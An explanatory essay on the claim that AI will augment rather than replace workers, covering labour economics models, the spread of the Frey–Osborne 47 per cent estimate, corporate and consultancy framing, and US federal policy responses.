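# The claim that AI will augment workers, not replace them, and its effect on labour and safety policy

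## What does it mean to say AI will augment workers rather than replace them?

Since the mid-2010s, technology companies, consultancies, journalists and governments have often claimed that artificial intelligence (AI) will augment workers, not replace them, usually in response to fears that machines will put large numbers of people out of work. They expect AI to help with a person's work, or take over some of it, while the person stays in the job and gets more done. The term "augmentation narrative" covers all such statements.

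The fear is much older than AI. In 1964 US President Lyndon B. Johnson appointed a national commission on automation, which concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The MIT economist David Autor (2015) notes in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that the commission also thought the disruption serious enough to recommend a guaranteed minimum income. These views are compatible because the economy as a whole can still provide work when particular people lose their jobs.

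Economists usually analyse work by task, such as answering a billing question or drafting a contract clause. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Automation means using AI to perform a task in place of a worker. Augmentation means using AI to increase what a worker can do while the worker still does part of the task. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up, and high exposure does not by itself mean that jobs will be lost.

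Whether a tool automates or augments work depends on whether one looks at the task or the whole job. Software that writes a support agent's emails automates a task but helps the agent do the job. It also depends on the worker. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) quotes the economist Ajay Agrawal and colleagues: "One worker's automation is another's augmentation". A tool that spares an expert some drudgery may let a less skilled person do the same task for the first time.

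Whether AI augments or replaces workers also depends on how easily employers can split jobs into separate tasks. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) point out that employers pay for jobs, not tasks. If a job is easy to split, AI takes some of the tasks and the job shrinks, but if splitting it is costly, the worker keeps all the tasks and AI improves the work.

### Complements and substitutes

A complement makes a worker's labour more valuable, and a substitute does the work instead. An anaesthetist's monitoring equipment is a complement; live translation software at a public event is a substitute for the interpreter. Steele and Cruz use a standard equation to show the difference. An office produces reports, Y, from software, A, and analysts' hours, H:

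Y = [αA^ρ + (1 − α)H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

α is the weight of the software, and ρ sets how easily one input can substitute for the other. Economists usually express that ease as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are hard to substitute for each other when σ is below 1 and easy to substitute when it is above 1.

Suppose both weights are one half and the office starts with 10 units of each input, which yields 10 reports. If the software becomes twice as effective, output rises to about 13.3 reports when σ is 0.5 and about 14.8 when σ is 5, so the office gains more when the software can easily stand in for people. But if each input earns what it adds at the margin, the analysts' share of income rises from a half to two thirds when σ is 0.5 and falls to a little over a third when σ is 5.

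### Autor's argument

Autor's 2015 essay explains why two centuries of labour-saving machines had not left people without work. Most production needs several inputs, all of them essential. When a machine makes some steps cheaper or more reliable, the steps that still need a person become more valuable. Autor borrows the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which one failed step ruins the whole product. Kremer named the model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

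Automating one step of a process can make human work on another step more valuable. Suppose a process has two steps and works only if both succeed, and each independently succeeds half the time. Perfecting the human step raises the success rate from 25 to 50 per cent. If a machine has already perfected the other step, the same improvement raises the rate from 50 to 100 per cent, which is twice the gain.

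Autor's best-known illustration is the bank teller. The number of US cash machines rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet teller employment rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run. Tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches grew by more than 40 per cent, partly because of deregulation. Tellers also spent more of their time selling loans and credit cards.

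Fortune (2026) published a version of the bank teller story in August 2026 as a guide to what AI may do to employment. But according to the Richmond Fed (2025), one of the regional US central banks, the number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 per cent since 2010. The history supports Autor's mechanism but also shows that its effect did not last.

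Autor had warned that the example "should not be taken as paradigmatic" and set out the conditions under which workers gain. They gain if they can do the tasks that the machine complements, so a builder who can use a shovel but not drive an excavator loses. They gain less if many others can easily do the remaining tasks, since newcomers hold wages down. Much also depends on whether customers buy more when the product gets cheaper, as they have with health care. Food purchases have not risen in proportion.

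The argument also assumes that some tasks will remain for people to do. In 2015 Autor expected flexibility, judgement and common sense to stay hard to automate, and found machine-learning tools "typically only so-so". That premise is much weaker now. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) describe AI that can make or support one-off, high-stakes decisions. They still expect it to do better as a collaborator than as a replacement in many cases, because a replacement has to be nearly flawless, while a tool that helps a worker, such as a stethoscope, does not. This reasoning weakens as AI's error rates fall.

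In the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) works through the limiting case. As long as some necessary tasks need people, the value of an extra worker grows in step with output. If machines can do every task, an extra worker is worth only the computing power they save, and that amount stays flat however rich the economy becomes.

The 2015 argument still has defenders for cases short of that limit. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, show that workers' income can rise when firms automate part of a job, because people can then concentrate on the bottleneck that remains. They conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks one by one, overstate displacement when the tasks depend on each other.

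### A forecast, a description and an aim

People mean three things when they say AI will augment workers rather than replace them. Some are predicting that jobs will survive, and some are describing how people already use AI, as a helper. Others are stating an aim, that companies ought to build AI that helps workers and governments ought to encourage them to. Speakers switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

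Even as a description of how people use AI now, augmentation can be hard to distinguish from replacement. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave some of 453 college-educated professionals access to ChatGPT for writing tasks typical of their occupations. Average time fell from 27 minutes to 17, and graders marked the results higher. But a third of the participants with access handed in ChatGPT's first answer unedited, and those who reported editing it worked for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in. In a passage that Autor reproduces in the 2026 slides, Noy and Zhang call it "not obvious" whether this points to displacement or augmentation. Usage counts from AI companies are also limited evidence for the forecast that AI will augment workers, since a record of a conversation does not show whether the user's employer later hired fewer people.

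The forecast that employment will hold up can also come true when machines replace workers rather than augment them. Agriculture employed 41 per cent of the US workforce in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000, according to Autor. Machines replaced farm labour, but the share of the population in paid work rose over the century because people moved into other industries.

Anyone who campaigns for augmentation as an aim has conceded that it is not a safe forecast. In a 2019 article for Project Syndicate, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued that AI could create new work for people but that the market was steering it towards automation instead. Patent filings also suggest a lean towards automation. *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) draws on an analysis of 24,758 AI patents from the previous decade and reports that most suit tasks where replacement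 is easier than collaboration. Patents are indirect evidence because they show what inventors wanted to protect, not what employers installed.

The aim of augmenting workers is also hard to define. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, and a salesperson could truthfully say that each one assists the mechanic. The first guides untrained people so closely that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the repair, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. The second helps trained mechanics with harder diagnoses, but it also lets novices compete with veterans. The third trains mechanics to service spacecraft, a new field with few existing workers to undercut.

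Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of technology and call only one, the kind that creates new tasks, unambiguously good for workers. Their verdict on tools that make people better at what they already do, such as an electric cable stripper for an electrician, is "ambiguous". The economist Joshua Gans objects that the paper leaves readers still not knowing what "pro-worker AI" is.

### How helping every worker can shrink the team

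A cable stripper lets an electrician work faster, but the employer may then need fewer electricians.

Take a team of ten support agents who each resolve 100 cases a week. An AI tool finds old cases and drafts replies, and each agent now resolves 150. If customers still bring 1,000 cases, the company needs fewer than seven agents. But each case now costs two thirds as much labour, and if the price falls in proportion, customers may ask for more. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage rise in quantity for each one per cent cut in price. With constant elasticity, cases grow by a factor of 1.5^e. Dividing by the new output per agent gives

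headcount = 10 × 1.5^(e − 1)

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Cases per week | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | about 7 |
| 0.5 | about 1,225 | about 8 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 10 |
| 2 | 2,250 | 15 |

The AI tool is the same in every row. The formula comes from a model in Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, where price equals the wage divided by output per worker, and employment equals demand divided by output per worker. Employment therefore rises with productivity if e, the elasticity of demand, is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. James Bessen sets aside complete replacement as rare, so the job losses in his model come from technology that augments workers. In a summary for VoxEU, he writes that productivity growth affects the pace of the change, while elasticity determines whether jobs rise or fall.

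The elasticity of demand can change over time. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but cloth consumption rose a hundredfold, so mill jobs multiplied. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, lower prices increased sales only slightly. Production jobs in broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of trade.

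The support-team sum rests on several assumptions:

- Every agent improves by the same half, wages stay put, and the quality of support does not change.
- The AI tool costs nothing, labour is the only cost, and competition forces the company to pass on the whole saving. If the company keeps the saving, demand stays where it was and the answer is about seven agents.
- Nothing else moves demand, such as rising incomes or a better product that prompts fewer complaints.
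- The AI helps agents and never closes a case alone.

The assumption about prices doesn't fit support well, because many companies give support away. The "price" is then an internal cost, and e measures how much more support managers choose to offer when it gets cheaper. A gain of one half is also high, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts most gains measured in real workplaces at 15 to 30 per cent. Steele and Cruz cite a call-centre experiment with about 5,000 people in which the gain was 14 per cent. With that gain, the formula turns ten agents into 9.4 at e = 0.5 and 11.4 at e = 2.

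The claim that AI will augment workers depends most on the assumption that AI never works alone. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) note in *Rebalancing AI* that firms hire based on how much one more worker would add, and that automation can raise average output per worker without raising that amount. If a team of ten agents has software that can close extra cases by itself, average output per agent rises, but an eleventh agent would add almost nothing.

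*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) presents a simulation in which AI systems compete with people for positions. At an elasticity of 1.5, where Bessen's formula implies more jobs, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. Displacement nearly vanishes only at elasticities of 4 and 8. The exact thresholds deserve little trust because they depend on the simulation's rules, but an elasticity just above 1 does not guarantee more jobs once AI can fill a post. At the elasticity of 1.5, reduced hiring also eliminates more human jobs than layoffs do (13.0 against 8.6). A real team could likewise shrink from ten people to eight because some leave and their posts are left unfilled, and its manager could truthfully say that AI had replaced nobody.

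### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

*New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes three forces in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model. Displacement lowers the demand for labour because machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect raises it because cheaper production lets firms expand and leaves customers with money to spend elsewhere. New tasks also raise it by giving people work that did not exist before, which economists call the reinstatement effect.

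Automation displaces more work than it creates when the machine is only slightly better or cheaper than the person. Acemoglu and Johnson call this "so-so automation" and give the example of self-checkout tills, which move the scanning to the customer and save little. The worker loses the task, and the saving is too small to create much demand elsewhere.

The productivity effect outweighs the displacement of workers only if the cost saving from automation is large and people spend it on things that still need human labour. Automation always lowers labour's share of output, so output has to grow enough to make up for the smaller share. If that share falls from 60 to 54 per cent, output must grow by more than 11 per cent before total pay rises.

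New tasks outweigh automation when technology creates work that needs scarce human skill as fast as machines take over the old work. Fibre-optic cabling created such work for electricians. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new work can pay badly when the skills it needs are easy to find. Amazon added over 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly of this kind, in warehousing and delivery. AI may also learn a new task soon after it appears, which would limit the benefit to workers.

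### What would count as a test

Anyone who forecasts that AI will augment workers has to say which workers, by what measure, by what date and compared with what. "Jobs will survive" is too vague, because new nursing jobs could offset the loss of bank-teller jobs in the total. A usable forecast would be that by 2030, the number of customer-support agents and the pay of newly hired agents will hold up at least as well as in similar occupations with low exposure to AI. The comparison is necessary because recessions and interest rates also affect employment. The forecast should also cover entry-level hiring separately, because a firm can shrink without layoffs by not hiring.

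The forecast also implies that customers will bring more cases. If each customer service agent handles half again as many cases and headcount stays the same, the total number of cases must also rise by half. If the total stays flat, the company needs fewer agents, whatever it says about replacement.

The description has to be tested differently, by checking whether the result gets worse without the person's contribution. In Noy and Zhang's experiment it did not, as graders gave participants who used ChatGPT no higher marks on average than ChatGPT's raw output. The aim is not a prediction about employment, so one can only check whether the people who profess it spend their money on tools that leave workers with harder and better-paid work.

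## Who spread the idea after 2013, and why?

Computer scientists talked about augmenting people long before anyone used the word to calm fears about jobs. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, logged his own working hours and reported that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparation, much of it clerical, such as plotting graphs and hunting for information. He wanted computers to take that over while people set the goals and judged the results. The engineer Douglas Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to understand and solve complex problems. He had diplomats, scientists and attorneys in mind, and his means of augmentation included language, methods and training as well as machines. Neither promised anything about employment. Licklider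 thought that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most of its work eventually, and he expected the partnership to fill the interim, which might last anywhere from 10 to 500 years.

### The 47 per cent

In September 2013, *The Future of Employment*, a paper by an economist and a machine-learning specialist at Oxford, estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation (Frey and Osborne, 2013).

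Frey and Osborne began with a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, where they and a group of machine-learning researchers read the descriptions of 70 occupations in O*NET, a US government database of jobs. They chose only occupations they felt confident about, and marked each one 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks and 0 if not. They then picked nine O*NET ratings of how much an occupation requires abilities that machines lacked at the time. The ratings cover dexterity, work in cramped spaces, creativity, and social skills such as negotiating and caring for others.

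Next they trained a statistical model, called a Gaussian process classifier, to predict the 1s and 0s from the nine ratings. The model gives each occupation a score, f, and converts it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 means even odds of automation. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7, which takes a score of about 0.85, and low-risk if the probability was below 0.3. They ran the model on 702 occupations and counted the workers in each group. The high-risk group held 47 per cent of workers, the medium group 19 per cent and the low-risk group 33 per cent.

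The 47 per cent figure is the share of workers in certain occupations, not a prediction of how many will lose their jobs. Frey and Osborne wrote that "we make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and any new work that automation might create. They also left out cases where a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks and frees time for other tasks, which matter most to advocates of augmentation. But readers had some reason to take the figure as a forecast, because Frey and Osborne described it as jobs they expected "could be automated relatively soon".

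The estimate also depends heavily on the 70 hand-marked occupations. To check the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the marks and had it predict the other half. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This shows that the marks fitted the nine ratings consistently, but the marks could still be wrong. If the group was too optimistic about driverless vehicles, for example, the model's predictions would have the same bias.

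Many people repeated the 47 per cent figure without the study's caveats. Even the American Action Forum, a US think tank that wanted to put such forecasts in perspective, wrote in *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* that the study had predicted that 47 per cent of jobs "could be lost". It listed The Washington Post, The Economist, Ars Technica and The Verge among the outlets that carried the prediction. In October 2019 two Australian economists, Michael Coelli and Jeff Borland, wrote in The Conversation's *Should we believe headlines* that most headlines about massive job losses over about the previous five years came from this one study.

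In 2015 the BBC worked with Frey and Osborne to turn the estimate into an online tool, "Will a robot take your job?", in which people could look up their own occupation. The page drew 1.3 million views on its first day and 2 million within a week, according to BBC figures cited in the University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*. In the same year the Bank of England's chief economist used the Oxford method to estimate that up to 15 million British jobs were at risk. Oxford wrote its account for a national assessment of university research, in which departments claim credit for their influence, so its broader claims to have transformed the debate deserve less weight.

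### Chess, and an answer for professionals

People who wanted to answer the alarm already had a story about chess. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat him in 1997, the world champion, Garry Kasparov, promoted games in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any mixture of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov retold the result in The New York Review of Books in 2010 and credited the amateurs' method of working with their machines. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT used the story in their books on automation as a model for workers, arguing that they should race with machines and not against them.

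Garry Kasparov's own loss to a computer helped the story spread when he told it. The story conceded that computers were stronger than people at chess but still gave people the deciding role. Because the winners were amateurs, readers without any special talent could imagine doing the same. But the tournament measured how well teams played, which doesn't show how many people an employer would keep. The amateurs' edge also depended on the chess programs of 2005, which still made mistakes that a person could catch.

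Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Julia Kirby, an editor at Harvard Business Review, wrote the version for managers. The magazine published their article "Beyond Automation" in June 2015, and their book, *Only Humans Need Apply*, followed in 2016. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Learning to Work with Our Increasingly Smart Machines* (2016) quotes their central advice to "reframe the threat of automation as an opportunity for augmentation". Davenport and Kirby wanted people to ask what new things they could achieve with better thinking machines, instead of the usual question of which tasks machines will soon do more cheaply.

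They offered workers five ways to stay useful. In slides for organisations, Davenport (2015) applied them to insurance underwriters, who decide which risks a company will cover:

- *Step in:* learn the underwriting software well enough to correct it.
- *Step up:* manage the insurer's whole portfolio of risks.
- *Step aside:* concentrate on talking to agents and customers.
- *Step narrowly:* specialise in something too small to be worth automating, such as insurance for dry cleaners.
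- *Step forward:* build the software.

This is sensible advice for one underwriter, but it is a weak prediction about underwriters in general. An insurer with a hundred of them doesn't need a hundred portfolio managers, and only a few can specialise in insuring dry cleaners. Davenport admitted as much in a talk at MIT, where he said that a firm might need eight lawyers instead of ten, a cut of a fifth in a profession the article was meant to reassure.

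Davenport and Kirby wrote their book for professionals who had assumed that automation was a problem for other people, and told them that workers mostly welcome machines that take away dull tasks. The book cheered up some of them, including a columnist in Canadian Lawyer who was drawn to its "shiny optimism" after a run of wearying books on the robot apocalypse. In *Joint Effort*, an extract from the book, Davenport and Kirby give the example of software that searches documents for evidence in lawsuits, and say that few lawyers objected to it. But lawyers weren't the only people who did that work. Frey and Osborne had put paralegals and legal assistants in their high-risk group and lawyers in the low-risk one, and expected the automation of legal research to complement the lawyers.

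### IBM's choice of words

In January 2017 IBM made augmentation a company principle. *Guiding ethics principles for the Cognitive Era*, a post on IBM's technical blog, reproduces the text that chief executive Ginni Rometty presented at Davos, the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Switzerland. In it, IBM says the purpose of its AI is "to augment human intelligence". The company also commits to being open about where it uses AI and what data trained it, and to helping people learn the skills to work with it. IBM also predicted that such systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency".

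Rometty told the CNN host Fareed Zakaria in an interview at Davos that the term "AI" was unappealing because it "said replacement of people" and "carries some baggage with it", according to TechTalks' *What Ginni Rometty teaches us about the true meaning of AI*. IBM therefore spoke of "cognitive" systems and of technologies that augment intelligence. At a panel the same week, Rometty said that for most businesses "it will not be man or machine", but also conceded, according to WRAL TechWire, that AI would make some jobs obsolete while creating others.

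IBM needed the reassurance partly because its own sales pitch was so strong. On stage, Rometty described a University of North Carolina trial in which Watson, IBM's AI platform, and a panel of cancer specialists reviewed the same 1,000 cases. According to Kuo's *An Insight, An Idea with Ginni Rometty*, Watson matched the panel's decisions in nearly all of them and found something more in 30 per cent. Zakaria asked what humans would do if a computer could do all that. Rometty answered that AI would simply augment human work, according to Zillman (2017) in *At Davos, IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Downplays Fears of a Robot Takeover*.

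IBM also had a lot of money at stake. It was trying to turn itself from a hardware, software and services company into a seller of "cognitive solutions" and cloud computing, and according to the blog post, its new strategic businesses brought in over 40 per cent of revenue. It needed hospitals, banks and insurers to want Watson, and their staff to put up with it. This doesn't mean Rometty was insincere. Kuo writes that persistent and sometimes well-founded misgivings about AI had prompted the principles, and a company worried about misuse might well draft something similar.

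A principle about a product's purpose doesn't bind the customers who buy it. In the same month, the Guardian reported that Fukoku Mutual Life, a Japanese insurer, was replacing 34 office staff with a system based on Watson. IBM could still say that the system augmented the remaining claims assessors.

The term "augmented intelligence" spread beyond IBM, and the American Medical Association adopted it in 2018. IBM made a similar argument to US lawmakers about medical software.

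### What the consultancies published, and what they sold

Consulting firms published alarming and reassuring figures side by side, sometimes from the same research. McKinsey reported in 2015 that companies could already automate 45 per cent of work activities. In January 2017 it reported that only 5 per cent of occupations could be fully automated. Both can be true, because machines can handle some of the activities in most jobs but all of them in very few. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had meanwhile estimated that 9 per cent of jobs were at high risk of automation. It looked at what people do in individual jobs instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike.

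| Estimate | Share of what | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | US workers, counting everyone in an occupation rated above 0.7 | Frey and Osborne, 2013 |
| 45% | Work activities that existing technology could take over | McKinsey, 2015 |
| 9% | Jobs at high risk, judged job by job | OECD, 2016 |
| 5% | Occupations that technology could take over completely | McKinsey, 2017 |
| About 60% | Jobs in which technology could take over at least 30% of activities | McKinsey, 2017 |

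These figures measure different things, so comparing 47 per cent with 5 per cent shows little about who was right. Outsiders also had trouble checking them. Frey told the New Statesman that McKinsey's analysis was "a black box" and that the OECD hadn't published enough to show that differences between jobs in the same occupation explained its lower figure. Frey was defending a rival estimate, but it is fair to expect a study that claims to correct another to publish that evidence.

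Accenture advises companies on technology, and builds and runs it for them. In *Human + Machine* (2018), two of its executives, Paul Daugherty and James Wilson, argued that companies gain most in what they called the "missing middle", where people train, explain and supervise AI systems and the systems extend what people can do. A company that accepts this has to redesign its processes, a service Accenture sells.

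In September 2018 the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meeting, issued a press release headlined *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025*. In the same headline, it promised that the robot revolution would still create 58 million net new jobs in five years. Two years earlier the Forum had forecast a net loss of about five million jobs in 15 major economies.

The World Economic Forum based the 58 million on a survey of personnel chiefs and other executives, which it ran largely through its own members. Its *Preparing the Future Workforce* (2018) gives the sample as 313 companies with more than 15 million employees. Their answers implied 0.98 million jobs lost and 1.74 million gained by 2022. The Forum then applied the same trends to all non-farm employees of large firms worldwide, in effect multiplying both numbers by about 76. That gave 75 million jobs lost and 133 million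 gained, a net gain of 58 million.

The full report, the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018), is more careful than its press release. It presents the 75 and 133 million figures as one set from a range of estimates, which readers should treat "with caution". The gains also include jobs that employers expected for reasons other than technology, such as a growing middle class in emerging economies, so the difference of 58 million can't be read as the number of jobs that augmentation would create or save. Nearly half of the companies expected automation to shrink their full-time workforce.

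Saadia Zahidi, who headed the Forum's work on the economy, also said that companies needed "to complement their automation plans with comprehensive augmentation strategies". There was some reason to doubt that they would do so, since only a third of those surveyed planned to retrain the workers most at risk. According to Supply Chain Dive, the report credited the phrase "augmentation strategy" to "a number of experts", so the Forum was repeating an existing idea.

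Employers overestimated how quickly automation would spread. In 2018 they told the World Economic Forum that machines would do 42 per cent of task hours by 2022, up from 29 per cent, but in the 2023 edition of the survey they put the share of tasks at 34 per cent. The Forum still forecasts a net gain in jobs. Eco-Business' *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) relays its latest figures, which are 170 million new roles and 92 million displaced by 2030.

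Both kinds of figure were useful to the firms that published them. The estimate that machines could do 45 per cent of all activities gives executives a reason to hire McKinsey to find out which ones, and the claim that almost no occupation will disappear gives them something reassuring to tell staff during the project. The Forum sells membership and access to its meetings, so it benefits when large companies see the future of work as an urgent problem they can manage together. A commercial motive doesn't make a figure wrong, and the OECD, which had no automation projects to sell, also produced an estimate far below 47 per cent.

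### A saying and a product name

The argument was eventually shortened to "AI won't take your job, but a person using AI will," a sentence whose origin is unclear. An early version came from radiology. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, replied in 2019 that radiologists who use AI would replace those who don't. The economist Richard Baldwin used the general form at a World Economic Forum event in 2023, and Harvard Business Review ran an article by Karim Lakhani that year with nearly the same words as its title. Heads of AI and chip companies have repeated it since.

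People usually offer the saying as comfort, but it still implies that someone loses a job. It presents workers as competing with each other rather than with machines, and makes keeping a job depend on learning the tools. That suits companies that sell tools or training. It also suits employers, because it leaves out their decision about how many people to keep.

Microsoft used the same idea in a product name. In June 2021 its subsidiary GitHub, which hosts programmers' code, announced GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types. GitHub called it an "AI pair programmer", after the practice of two programmers sharing one screen. In March 2023 Microsoft gave the Copilot name to an assistant in Word, Excel and its other office programs, and later to its general chatbot. The name implies that the user is the captain and is responsible for checking the output, which suits a company whose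 early AI products often made mistakes. Aviation is a mixed precedent for the claim that automation doesn't replace workers, because from the 1980s more automated airliners kept two pilots but flew without a flight engineer.

GitHub has kept the Copilot name even though the design it described has changed. In 2025 it added an AI agent under the same name that takes a task, writes the code in the background and hands the result to a person for review. A programmer working with the agent spends less time writing code and more time reviewing it.

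Frey and Osborne took a milder view in 2023, when they revisited their estimate in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* after the release of GPT-4. Ten years earlier they had rated journalists, scientists and software engineers at low risk because they expected creative and social work to stay with people. They now accepted that chatbots could do much that used to need human social intelligence, and expected call-centre operators and travel agents to vanish. They still thought in-person work was fairly safe and that AI was unlikely to replace people completely in creative work. A summary from their university's Oxford Internet Institute, *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, added that firms would mostly keep a human in the loop to review the output, because AI systems make things up. Part of this optimism came from a guess that language models might be close to their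 limits, which proved wrong as models improved enormously.

### What the press printed

Zillman's report from Davos set Rometty's assurances beside the 47, 9 and 45 per cent estimates, so readers could see that the experts disagreed. WRAL TechWire's report on the same week quoted only Rometty, although Microsoft's chief executive and the head of MIT's Media Lab had joined the discussion.

The best-known counts of press coverage measure AI in general, not the argument about jobs. A 2017 study by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of 30 years of New York Times articles found that coverage of AI had been consistently more hopeful than gloomy, but that worries about its effect on work had grown in recent years. Horvitz worked at Microsoft, which sells AI, but the company had little reason to want a finding that these worries were growing.

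In a 2018 study for the Reuters Institute, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and about six times as many as from government.

Neither study compared how often articles said AI would replace workers with how often they said it would assist them, so neither can show which message readers saw more often. There is evidence from Britain that companies had the largest voice in coverage of AI, and evidence from headlines after 2013 that alarm about jobs was easy to find.

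## How did the idea affect government policy on AI and jobs?

In December 2016, a month before Barack Obama left office, White House advisers used the technology industry's vocabulary in a report on jobs. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (Executive Office of the President, 2016) said that many people in the industry called much of AI "Augmented Intelligence" to stress that it helped people with their work and did not replace them. It gave the example of IBM's Watson, which might spot some cancers earlier, though a health professional would still have to explain the options to the patient. The advisers expected demand for workers to grow most in jobs like the health professional's, where people complement the machines.

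The advisers cited two estimates of the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two, 9 per cent from the OECD and 47 per cent from Frey and Osborne, and did not choose between them. They noted that shrinking and closing businesses already eliminate about 6 per cent of US jobs every three months, while other businesses add slightly more. If 47 per cent of jobs disappeared evenly over ten years, the loss would be about 1.2 per cent a quarter, a fifth of the ordinary turnover. The advisers thought the economy could absorb change on this scale, depending on how fast it came and whether it affected occupations that people find hard to leave.

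The Council of Economic Advisers, the president's in-house economists, sorted Frey and Osborne's results by wage and found that 83 per cent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4 per cent of those paying over $40. The council also estimated that self-driving vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs. It put 80 to 100 per cent of heavy-truck drivers' jobs at risk, but only 30 to 40 per cent of school-bus drivers' jobs, because someone still has to look after the children. It left out people who drive only a little, such as salespeople, because self-driving cars would augment their work by freeing time for other tasks.

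The most expensive remedy the advisers costed was training. The main federal programme trained only about 175,000 people a year. They wanted to raise its budget from $3 billion to $18 billion, enough at $6,000 a head to retrain another 2.5 million people annually. They also proposed:

- stronger unemployment insurance
- wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a laid-off worker takes a lower-paid job
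- emergency aid for families in crisis
- more bargaining power for workers

They advised the administration, without being asked, that the government might need new rules on hiring software that copies the biases of an existing workforce. They did not propose advance notice of AI layoffs or any limit on replacing people.

### "Not even on our radar screen"

Donald Trump's first Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said in a March 2017 interview that the loss of human jobs to AI was "not even on our radar screen" and was 50 to 100 years away, according to Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017). He also expected robots in our lifetime to do dull tasks such as folding towels, freeing people for more important work, as Nextgov's *Trump's Treasury Secretary Says One of the Top Threats to US Jobs* reports. On the day of the interview, the consultancy PwC estimated that 38 per cent of US jobs were at high risk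 of automation by the 2030s.

Mnuchin's claim that AI was half a century away implied that the government needed no policy on it, while his separate claim that AI would free people for better work implied that somebody would have to teach them that work. An offhand answer in an interview is weak evidence of what a government did, and the first Trump administration did act on skills. In 2018 Trump asked companies to sign a pledge to train workers, and in February 2019 he ordered agencies to make AI a priority in existing fellowship programmes. His administration did not take up wage insurance or the sixfold increase in training money.

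### Biden's principles for employers

Joe Biden's administration asked more of employers, mostly without the force of law. Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI, signed in October 2023, required the Labor Department to draw up principles for employers. The department published eight in May 2024, asking employers to involve workers in decisions about AI, tell them when it is in use, keep people in charge of important employment decisions, take care with workers' data, and retrain or otherwise support people whose jobs change.

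The order also required the department to review whether unemployment insurance and training programmes could cope with job losses from AI, and to remind employers that they must pay for all hours worked when AI monitors or augments their staff. Biden's officials treated augmentation as a possible cause of lost pay, for example if software counts only the minutes a person spends typing.

Employers could ignore the principles without penalty. The administration created no new income support for people who lost jobs to AI and did not require employers to announce AI layoffs. Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025.

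### The 2025 AI Action Plan

Six months later the claim that AI would augment workers became part of stated federal policy. In the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), three senior officials wrote that AI would improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it".

Elsewhere in the plan, officials prepared for AI to replace workers. They told the Labor Department to use spare funds to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, and to help states identify them. They told the Defense Department to list workflows for AI to automate, and to switch permanently to the automated versions wherever they succeeded. Federal agencies were to give language models, with training, to every employee whose work could benefit. The government was planning to automate some of its own work and augment the people doing the rest.

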